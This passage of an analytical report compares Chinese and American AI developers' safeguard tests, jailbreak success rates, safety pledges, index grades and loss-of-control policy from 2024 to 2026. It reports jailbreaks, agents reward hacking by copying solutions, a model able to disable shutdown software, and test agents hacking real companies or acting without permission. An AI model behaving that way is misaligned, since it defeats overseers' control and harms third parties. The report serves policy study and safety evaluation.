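| o4-mini | US | 87.7 | 100 | 74.8 |

The laboratory's complete results contain ten scores for Chinese models and ten for American ones, including separate scores for some models run with and without reasoning. The Chinese models scored almost as high on hazardous knowledge, averaging 81 percent against 84 percent for the American models, but they refused far fewer of the sophisticated requests, averaging 25 percent against 68 percent.

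Open weights don't explain this gap. All the Chinese models were open-weight, but so were Meta's four Llama models, which refused 57 percent on average. Nationality doesn't fully explain it either. A French open-weight model refused only 18 percent, and Google's Gemini refused fewer plain requests than R1-0528 did.

R1-0528 came close to GPT-4o on the sophisticated requests, which fits DeepSeek's description of the original R1 in Nature. R1-0528 also answered 94 percent of malicious requests in CAISI's test. The two results are compatible because CAISI used a jailbreak and the Shanghai researchers did not. R1-0528 had learned to refuse many dangerous questions, but a jailbreak easily overcame those refusals.

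The Shanghai result is the best early evidence for the claim that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones, because a state-affiliated Chinese laboratory had little reason to make American models look good.

In version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese. They updated the work on cyberattack, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but not on biology and chemistry. In the cyberattack tests, the models still failed at long, complex tasks and rarely recovered from errors.

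Liu and colleagues' most worrying finding was that a model became dishonest on unrelated subjects too when bad examples made up only 1 to 5 percent of its training data. They also found that explicitly telling agents to behave safely gave "only superficial protection" against the unsafe behavior that agents develop as they add to their own memory and tools.

Other Chinese researchers are building tests of the same kind. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents one from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and several partners.

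### CAICT's tests of coding models

CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models in July 2025 and published the full results that November. Nine were from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. CAICT graded one model as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk.

The rates behind these grades, as AI Safety in China reports them, are poor. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 percent of advanced prompt attacks. When CAICT asked them to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, they resisted 53.7 percent of the time.

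CAICT, a body close to the Chinese government, has measured the catastrophic risk of AI helping with cyberattacks and told the public that most of the country's coding models had inadequate protection. It did not include American models, so its results can't show whether Chinese coding models are worse than American ones.

CAICT had not narrowed its testing to hallucinations by early 2025. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes the newsletter ChinAI, had concluded otherwise but withdrew the claim in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) because he had missed the coding tests.

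Ding's main complaint is that CAICT keeps most of the results anonymous. A company choosing a coding model can't tell which two are high-risk, and a bad grade causes a developer little embarrassment. CAICT also reported that harmful output from a 2025 Chinese reasoning model tripled under attack, but did not name the model. It did name R1 in a joint test with the payments company Ant Group. They found "sensitive" content, a category that could include politics as well as weapons, in 6 percent of the model's reasoning.

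In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register their models for a new round of tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The scheme is voluntary, so companies with weak safeguards can stay out, and the average result may overstate the safety of the industry's models.

### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform repeats the same kinds of measurement over time. Its first report covered models from 15 developers and four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Concordia AI summarised the report in *10 key insights* (2025).

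The index for each risk rises with a model's capability score and falls with its safety score. The capability score comes from benchmarks of what the model can do, such as exploit software flaws or find mistakes in a laboratory procedure. The safety score comes from benchmarks of how it behaves, such as how often it refuses harmful questions, resists 31 kinds of jailbreak and answers honestly.

A risk index like this can rise even when a model's safeguards stay the same. Suppose the index were the capability score multiplied by the share of harmful behaviour that safeguards fail to stop. A model that scored 50 for capability and 60 for safety would get 50 × 0.4 = 20. A successor that scored 75 for capability and the same for safety would get 30, which is 50% more. Concordia AI's own formula may weigh the scores differently, but a rising index alone is not enough to show that a developer has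 become careless.

In the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest index rose by 31 percent for cyberattack, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. The groups of models behaved differently:

- OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low on all four risks.
- DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, another Chinese developer's models, rose early and then fell on cyberattack, biology and chemistry.
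- Grok, from the American company xAI, rose sharply on loss of control.
- Hunyuan, from the Chinese company Tencent, rose steeply on biology.

These results support a narrower claim than that Chinese developers are reckless. The top two American developers were ahead of everyone else, and only their models consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks. But Grok, also American, did worse than a simple contrast between the countries would suggest, and several Chinese developers were improving. Open-weight models had about the same safety scores as closed ones except on biology, where they scored notably lower.

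Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026, announced in May in its *AI Safety in China*, found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. This is plausible because a developer can train a model to refuse a known kind of request, but the model has to be honest even in situations nobody has thought of. The Shanghai findings on deception are consistent with Concordia AI's finding.

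Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026. Its August update reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. New tests or a new scoring method in version 2.0 could explain some of the rise, but models' ability to attack software had also grown quickly that year.

### Newer models in 2026

CAISI continued to test new Chinese models. In November 2025, it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable, and CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's summary covered capability and cost but not safeguards, so it can't show whether DeepSeek had fixed the problems of 2025.

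FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, did test V4 Pro's safeguards that month. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), attackers with little skill got past them in 98 to 100 percent of cases in every area tested, including CBRN weapons and cyberattack. FAR.AI also found that V4 Pro still had a publicly known weakness from the previous model. This is stronger evidence of carelessness than a high attack success rate alone, because DeepSeek could have known about the problem and had time to deal with it.

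CAISI's most thorough published safeguard test of a Chinese model that year was of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June. The results in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) were mixed:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious cyber requests | Refused most of them, with or without a public jailbreak | No overall ranking |
| 10 tasks in building attacks on software flaws, without openly malicious wording | Never refused | No overall ranking |
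| Sensitive questions about biology | Answered fewer than other Chinese models | American models answered far fewer |
| 31 public hijacking attacks | No successful hijacking | No overall ranking |
| Hijacking attacks adapted to each model | Held out longer than other open-weight models | Closed American models held out longer still |

In 2025 DeepSeek's models failed badly in tests of both jailbreaking and hijacking. GLM-5.2 did much better in both, but it comes from a different company, so its results don't show that DeepSeek had improved. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so a successful jailbreak doesn't always give an attacker anything useful. But GLM-5.2 did not refuse to build attacks on software as long as nobody described them as malicious, and an attacker can easily leave that description out.

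CAISI also noted that Z.ai had published no results of its own on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards. Z.ai may have tested these privately, but a business that downloaded GLM-5.2 in June had to rely on outsiders for this information.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how little a simple refusal test can reveal. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that it answered only 0.3 percent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under attack, it answered up to 99.4 percent. Someone who ran only the first test would call it one of the safest models in the world. (CAISI's evaluation of an earlier version, Kimi K3, played a part in the debate over open-weight releases.)

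American safeguards also fail, though less often. In July 2026, Cisco tested the major chatbots for help with biological weapons and found none fully resistant, with attack success rates of up to 88 percent (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) from Gray Swan, an American security start-up, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 2.9 percent for biological weapons and 1.4 percent for chemical weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 6.2 percent for biological weapons and 5.7 percent for chemical weapons.

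Gray Swan's 2.9 percent and FAR.AI's 99.4 percent measure different things. Gray Swan counts single attempts, while FAR.AI's figure is the highest rate it reached with an attack that worked. An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 2.9 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can ban a user who keeps trying, but a persistent attacker may still succeed even when the rate per attempt is low. Only tests with the same attacks and the same number of tries can show how much two models differ.

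### Why the results differ

Some test results appear to contradict each other because they cover different versions of a model. "DeepSeek" can mean R1 of January 2025, R1-0528 or V4 Pro. Shanghai AI Laboratory found that R1-0528 refused four times as many sophisticated biological requests as V3-0324, released two months earlier, so one version's refusal rate is weak evidence about the next version's.

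How a model is accessed for testing matters just as much. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus models through the companies' services, with extra filters switched on. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 from downloaded weights, without such filters. CAISI acknowledged that tests of the Chinese companies' own services might give different results. The comparison is fair as a measure of what an attacker can get, since an attacker can download the weights, but it may understate how safe Z.ai's own service is.

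Filters do not protect every Chinese service, however. FAR.AI wrote that anyone with access to V4 Pro through its API, which lets other software use the hosted model, could exploit the old weakness without downloading anything.

Language could also affect the scores. The filing procedure gives Chinese developers a strong reason to train models to refuse Chinese-language requests on the officially listed subjects, while most public benchmarks are in English. A model could therefore do well in a provincial regulator's test and badly in an American one. DeepSeek's multilingual tests are useful here, but few testers publish results for the same requests in both languages.

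There are also two reasonable ways to choose the American models. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. A buyer choosing a product in June would want to compare GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of the newest American models, as most comparisons do. Comparing it with GPT-5.2 is better for judging whether Z.ai is more reckless than OpenAI, because it shows what each company did when its model reached the same level. Comparisons with the newest models will usually make Chinese companies look worse, because American developers have had longer to improve their safeguards. Such comparisons can still be fair, because a developer that follows others can copy their published safeguards too.

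Nearly every tester has something to gain from the results. CAISI's tasks include advancing American leadership in AI, and Cisco and Gray Swan sell AI security, so they benefit commercially from alarming results. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to Lutnick that one head of CAISI had been forced out after four days and another had resigned after three months. He also asked why CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship.

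Chinese testers have ties of their own. CAICT depends on companies to take part in its tests. Concordia AI helped Shanghai AI Laboratory write the framework behind its tests, so the two are not fully independent. Concordia AI also wrote a framework for open-weight models with Z.ai staff, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, has publicly argued that China takes AI safety seriously.

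Findings that go against a tester's interest deserve the most weight. Shanghai AI Laboratory found much lower refusal rates in Chinese models, and Concordia AI gave its lowest risk scores to American ones, while CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack. Together, these results are strong evidence that Chinese models have had weaker safeguards on average, especially on biology, and that safeguards differ among Chinese developers.

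### A dangerous capability is not a weak safeguard

Testers sometimes combine a model's capability and its safeguards in one number, which can mislead. In its test on laboratory procedures, Shanghai AI Laboratory based the "safety score" on how many mistakes a model failed to find, so a model that was worse at biology counted as safer. The score is a sensible measure of danger, but it doesn't measure the developer's precautions.

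American models often had more dangerous capabilities than Chinese ones. In one of the laboratory's 2025 tests, human experts found and fixed 38.4 percent of the errors planted in biological procedures. OpenAI's o4-mini fixed 45.1 percent and Claude 4 Sonnet 44.6 percent, but R1-0528 fixed only 20.9 percent. On a second test, however, R1-0528 had the highest score of any model, 76.9 percent, compared with 79 percent for experts.

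CAISI's 2026 results on hacking show a similar gap. One benchmark tested whether models could build attacks on flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4 percent of the possible goals, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 38.1 percent, and Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached 57.2 percent. CAISI switched off the American companies' extra filters for this test to measure what the models could do. The public could use Opus 4.8 only with those filters on.

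Anthropic therefore had the more dangerous model and the stronger protection. Whether that is safer than Z.ai's weaker model with weaker protection depends on how well Anthropic's safeguards hold and on who can get around them. Almost anyone can get around GLM-5.2's safeguards, because its weights are public. The capability of such a model limits what an attacker can do with it, and that capability is rising. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, four months before GLM-5.2 was free to download.

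## What Chinese developers do about safety, 2024 to 2026

The charge of recklessness is about what a developer does before releasing a model, which tests of the finished model show only indirectly. Chinese companies have made promises about what they will do before a release, and outsiders can compare those promises with what the companies have published since.

### The promises of 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese developer to sign. Singer reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies, and thinks their absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest.

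That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments of their own. CAICT announced them, and an industry alliance under the guidance of the industry ministry led the work. Singer finds some of the wording identical to the Seoul text and believes it directly inspired the Chinese one. The main clauses compare like this:

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
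|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-team models for severe threats | The same |
| Openness | Tell governments and the public about models' abilities, limits and risks | The same |
| Organisation | Build internal structures for the security of frontier systems | The same |
| Research and use | Study the risks further and apply AI to global problems | The same |
| Red lines | Define intolerable risks and the steps to take if a model reaches them | No comparable system |
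| Data and infrastructure | Less detailed | A fuller set of security requirements |
| Open-source models | No specific clause | Take appropriate safety measures |

The missing red lines are the most important difference. A company's tests might show that its model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. A Seoul signatory should already have decided whether that risk is intolerable, and it has promised not to deploy the model if it can't bring the risk down. A company that signed only the Chinese text could release the model without breaking its promise to test. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive to a government that wanted to show support for AI after cracking down on technology companies. The Chinese text is stronger on open-source models, though each company decides what "appropriate" means.

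Both sets of promises are voluntary, but the Seoul signatories each agreed to publish a frontier safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Such a framework is a policy that links dangerous capabilities to tests and required protections. Z.ai and the French developer Mistral, both signatories, still had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index is a report card on AI companies from an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

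The signatories of the Chinese pledge have reported very little about dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek did publish a safety evaluation of R1 in Nature, though belatedly. For V4, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of tests for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, automated AI research or deception. That is hard to reconcile with a promise of openness about risks, and it means outsiders cannot check whether DeepSeek kept its promise to test. One of the institute's reviewers dismissed such pledges as "generic and used only as a reference".

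The pledge may still lead to regulation. Singer points out that the same alliance drew up recommendations and a joint pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that these became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But as of mid-2026, China had no binding national rule on frontier risks, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### What five companies do

Evidence about company practice is incomplete. The institute examined DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai up to 3 June 2026 but left out Moonshot and ByteDance. Later evidence includes Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A company marked "none known" in the table may have done the work privately.

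| Company | Safety framework | Own tests for CBRN, cyber and loss of control | Safety report at release | Outside testing | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None by June 2026 | None reported for V4 | None known for V4 | Concordia AI, at DeepSeek's request; also CAISI and CAICT | No public figure |
| Alibaba | None by June 2026 | None reported for Qwen 3.5 Max | None known | CAICT, on coding models | A Qwen team and a company security team |
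| Moonshot | None known | None known | A technical report with Kimi K3; no separate safety report known | UK AISI and CAISI, on Kimi K3's cyber capabilities | No public figure |
| Z.ai | None by June 2026 | Safety tests of GLM-5, without details | A technical report with a hacking score but no risk assessment | CAISI, on GLM-5.2; CAICT, on coding models | A dedicated team of unknown size |
| ByteDance | None known | Part of a new department's work | None known | Planned | A new department, hiring ten researchers |

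Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2 percent on CyberGym, which measures whether an AI system can find flaws in real open-source software. This is a test of ability rather than safety, and a high score gives customers who write code a reason to buy the model. A risk assessment would also have covered how useful that ability is to an attacker and which protections the model therefore needs. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 includes such an assessment for weapons. Nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed the model, and Anthropic concluded from this and other tests that the release required strong safeguards.

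DeepSeek has begun paying for outside testing. According to Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro 0813, published on 26 November 2026, DeepSeek commissioned the work and agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the results. Concordia AI chose the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto them. A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported a Chinese safety group's finding that DeepSeek's latest model had better controls than its predecessors but could still disable software meant to shut it down.

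A developer that didn't care about safety would be very unlikely to commission a report it could not veto. But the timing limits what the assessment proves. If "0813" is a date, as in earlier DeepSeek version names, the report appeared more than three months after the model, so the public had no such report when deciding whether to use the model. The fact that the developer paid for the assessment is a weaker objection, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI also pay their outside testers, according to the Future of Life Institute.

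In late October, Concordia AI reported that Moonshot was curbing the use of Kimi for cyber offence. But limits that depend on monitoring requests or closing accounts work only on the company's own service, and Moonshot had already released Kimi K3's weights. The British and American institutes had at least examined the model's hacking abilities before that release.

### DeepSeek and reward hacking

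DeepSeek has also published research on reward hacking in its own training. Developers often train agents by automatically scoring their attempts at a task and strengthening whatever behaviour scored well. Reward hacking happens when an agent gets the score without doing the task. For example, an agent that has to repair a faulty program may be scored on whether the program then passes a set of tests. The agent could work out the repair, or it could copy the correct version if someone has left it in the project's saved history. Both earn full marks, so the training may teach the agent to look for shortcuts.

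DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in a paper that agents already learn to exploit loopholes in this way, according to DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026). Concordia AI's newsletter also covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing the problem. Other Chinese developers have this problem too. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the training environments Xiaomi published with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through the saved history.

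This research is relevant to loss of control, because people can't safely give wide powers to an agent that has learned to satisfy its checker instead of following its instructions. But it is only modest evidence of caution. An agent that cheats in training also does worse work for customers, so even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk would want to fix the cheating. The paper does show that DeepSeek was willing to describe an embarrassing fault in public.

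### ByteDance's new department

The clearest organisational change came in October 2026, when ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, set up a department for alignment (making models act as people intend) and preparedness (getting ready for dangerous capabilities before they appear). TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) reports that Yan Lin leads it and answers to the head of Seed, Wu Yonghui. The department's first members come from the Responsible AI team and the chat team. They will write rules for model behaviour, run safety evaluations, train models for alignment and monitor risks. Their work covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and keeping agents within the limits people have authorised.

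ByteDance's Seed advertised ten research jobs in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that Seed promised the safety team computing power comparable to what the teams building its frontier models get, and said it would seek independent testing. The Paper, a state-backed newspaper, called Seed the first Chinese frontier laboratory with a separate safety and alignment department.

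The promised computing power matters more than the department's name, because safety researchers without it can write guidelines but can't retrain a large model or run an agent through thousands of trials. Yan's place in the hierarchy is less reassuring, because Yan's manager is also responsible for getting models built. The reports don't mention any power to delay a release. TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) describes a company-wide department for "AI data and safety" that ByteDance had already formed in August, so responsibility may also be divided. The first good evidence of what the new department can do will be a safety report published with a model.

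Nobody has reliable figures for safety staff at the other companies. CMLKevin and Sun estimate that each main Chinese developer has only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and harm reduction. They run a safety community whose students often work at these companies, so they may well hear things that outsiders don't. But they don't explain how they reached the estimate, so it is only anecdotal, and they have a reason to stress the shortage because they hope to place their own auditors inside the laboratories. The estimate presumably leaves out the people who filter content and prepare filings for the regulator.

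### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has tried to rate companies' safety practices on a single scale. The July 2026 edition of its index uses 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collect public documents and send each company a survey, which Z.ai answered but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Seven outside experts then grade the areas they know, without fixed weights for the indicators. The institute converts the grades to points, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, averages them for each area, and then averages the six areas.

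These are the overall scores and the scores in the three areas most relevant to the charge of recklessness. The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Country | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ |
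| Google DeepMind | US | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | China | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | US | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the gap between those averages, so nationality is a poor guide to a company's grade. All three Chinese scores fell over the half-year. Stricter grading probably explains some of that decline, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's risk assessment scores also fell.

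Critics can object that the index rewards disclosure in a Western form. Several indicators give a company credit for reporting to the G7, which doesn't include China, signing the European Union's code of practice, or answering the institute's own survey. A safety assessment that a Chinese developer files confidentially with the CAC can't earn public credit in the same way. The institute concedes much of this, calling a fair comparison "challenging" and suggesting that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises because they expect the government to set the rules. It gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, and one of them, Yi Zeng, heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

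One way to check the objection is to look at the grades for "current harms". These depend largely on how models perform on public benchmarks and on companies' records of incidents, and less on the form of a company's paperwork. Z.ai and Alibaba share fourth place in this area, well ahead of Meta and xAI. The overall scores therefore do make the two Chinese companies look somewhat worse than their products.

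The objection is much weaker for the three F grades in risk assessment. The filing procedure doesn't require tests for weapons or loss of control, so a confidential filing is unlikely to contain the missing results. A report also doesn't have to follow a Western template, so DeepSeek could publish its biology tests in Chinese, in any format, and the reviewers could grade them. Disclosure is also a precaution when a company publishes its model's weights, because the businesses that host the model need to know which protections to add.

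The institute admits that public evidence can't reliably show whether a company is neglecting safety or keeping its safety work secret. Its criticism of Chinese companies' strategy is easier to defend. It calls leaving the gravest risks entirely to government guidance "complete passivity". Relying on the government would be reasonable if China had issued detailed guidance on those risks, but it had not.

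### What safety papers show about companies

Defenders of China's record often cite its research output, as Tse did in Time. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports the newest figures, from Concordia AI, which counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. That is a rise of nearly 60 percent in ten months, although single months can be misleading because researchers tend to finish papers around conference deadlines.

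Most of this work happens outside the companies. Of the 28 key research groups that Concordia AI identified, 20 are at universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory alone co-wrote about one paper in ten. A professor at Tsinghua can find a new way to detect deception without anyone at Moonshot using it, and a company can use published methods without writing any papers itself.

The figures are better evidence of the supply of safety researchers. China is training people who could staff departments like ByteDance's, so a developer that wants to hire them can't claim that the subject is unknown in the country. A shortage of jobs may limit the field more than a shortage of researchers. Nick Corvino, writing for ChinaTalk in October, found few established full-time posts for independent safety researchers and said they had "basically no money". Without independent groups, outside criticism of Chinese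 companies depends on foreigners, state bodies and a few firms, such as Concordia AI, that may have those companies as clients.

### American accidents in the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from leading American developers broke into foreign companies' systems during safety tests. Many people in Washington would have treated the same behaviour by Chinese agents as proof of recklessness. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Testers had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

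Anthropic judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta and Google confirmed their own incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

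OpenAI has also been linked to another incident that summer, at Hugging Face, the site where developers share open models. The newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* included a timeline of the incident. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), from the British research institute Chatham House, mentions both the incident and the Chinese model in its full title.

Some of the companies with the best grades in the index failed to keep a hacking test away from real networks, which is an elementary precaution. Good marks for published policies evidently don't guarantee careful engineering. The agents' capability made the failure worse, because a weaker agent on the same open connection might have achieved nothing.

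Testing also partly explains the incidents. A developer that never tests its models' hacking skills can't have an accident during a test, so a clean record may only mean that it has tested less. The public knows the details largely because the American companies confirmed the incidents and Anthropic published its own assessment. The closest Chinese case in the index is an Alibaba incident in which an agent acted without permission, and the reviewers credited the company with handling it properly. One disclosed case from the whole Chinese industry is too little evidence to show that its agents behave better.

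### A national failing or an industry's

By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a safety framework and detailed results from dangerous-capability tests, while no Chinese company in the Future of Life Institute's index had published either. The gap between Chinese and Western companies mostly disappears below those three. xAI published a framework, but the index's reviewers found "gaping holes" in its testing, and Mistral did no better than DeepSeek. The institute concluded that "Inadequate safety is a global problem, not a regional one."

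Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier pledges to pause if a model came close to a red line, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, said of new systems that companies were "planning to release them even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". None of the American or Chinese companies ran controlled trials to measure how much the models in the index help people cause harm.

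A shortage of computing power may help explain the Chinese companies' weaker record. Almost every AI researcher whom Lawfare contributors met in China complained of the shortage, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that Chinese laboratories "talk about it all the time". Thorough testing uses a lot of computing power. When outside testers measured GPT-5.5's hacking skills, some trials let it process up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A laboratory without enough computing power to serve all its customers will be tempted to skip such trials.

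A shortage of chips is a plausible excuse for running fewer safety tests, but a poor one for not publishing the tests a company has run. A safety framework needs hardly any chips, and a few people can write one in some months. The shortage also doesn't explain why xAI, which has enormous data centres, received an F.

Competition explains more, and it affects both countries. CMLKevin and Sun heard from employees that Chinese project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities, and that people in the laboratories widely see slower development as too great a disadvantage. American companies' policies reflect the same pressure. In one reviewer's summary, strict application "is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". If every company makes its precautions depend on what its competitors do, all of them can relax their rules and blame each other.

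The law is probably the main reason American companies publish so much more. New state laws in California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and the Future of Life Institute noticed that frameworks became fuller as American and European deadlines approached. Chinese law doesn't require this. Chinese developers already run the tests required for filing and would very likely test for weapons risks too if the CAC asked, so the government is partly to blame for what they leave out.

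## Loss of control in Chinese plans, speeches and draft laws, 2026

Loss of control was a minor topic in Chinese policy before 2026. TC260 had listed it in two Frameworks, and as late as November 2025 CAICT ranked it a "medium-low priority". In 2026 it appeared in a speech by Xi, guidelines for AI agents, a third Framework and the Party's main theory journal. This was probably because agents had spread to ordinary Chinese users, and because advanced models had started doing things that were only hypothetical in the earlier Frameworks. Very little of the new language has become a duty that regulators can enforce.

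### The Five-Year Plan and the push for adoption

In March the legislature adopted the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, which sets China's economic and social priorities. The planning agency, the NDRC, presents the plan's AI policy largely as a way to spread the technology. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, described how the government would extend "AI+", its campaign to use AI across the economy. According to Caijing's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系* (2026), the government will start with dangerous, dirty and tiring work such as mining and emergency rescue. It will also build test centres for AI in manufacturing, energy, transport and health care, and write detailed plans for key industries.

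China's State Council wants adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Channing Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation that studies technological competition. A government that wants agents in mines and power stations within four years has a practical reason to keep them controllable, but also a strong reason not to delay them.

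### Warnings about agents

OpenClaw, the open-source agent that spread through China early in the year, gave officials their first large case. They warned mostly about everyday failures. The national computer emergency response team warned of hidden instructions, malicious plug-ins and the risk that OpenClaw could misread what its user wanted. The Ministry of State Security's "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" added that the agent could spread misinformation. Concordia AI reports that the manual's name drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote, and that readers forwarded a People's Daily article about the emergency team's warning over 100,000 times on WeChat.

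The AI Industry Alliance, which had led the work on the 2024 safety pledge, focused on the cloud companies that host OpenClaw, presumably because a few companies are easier to check than millions of users. It collected good practices and ran security tests. Thirteen companies had already signed its commitments on agent safety in early February. CAICT's first published results of the year suggest that this work was needed. The agents it tested on phones and other devices rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

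In May the CAC issued joint guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), developers have to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data and software flaws.

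"Loss of control" probably covers both a payment agent that malfunctions and a system that resists shutdown. A company needs a working off switch in both cases, but a switch designed for a malfunctioning agent may fail against a system that works around it.

### The reaction to Mythos

In April Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* describes how Mythos had put AI safety back on the agenda between Washington and Beijing by May.

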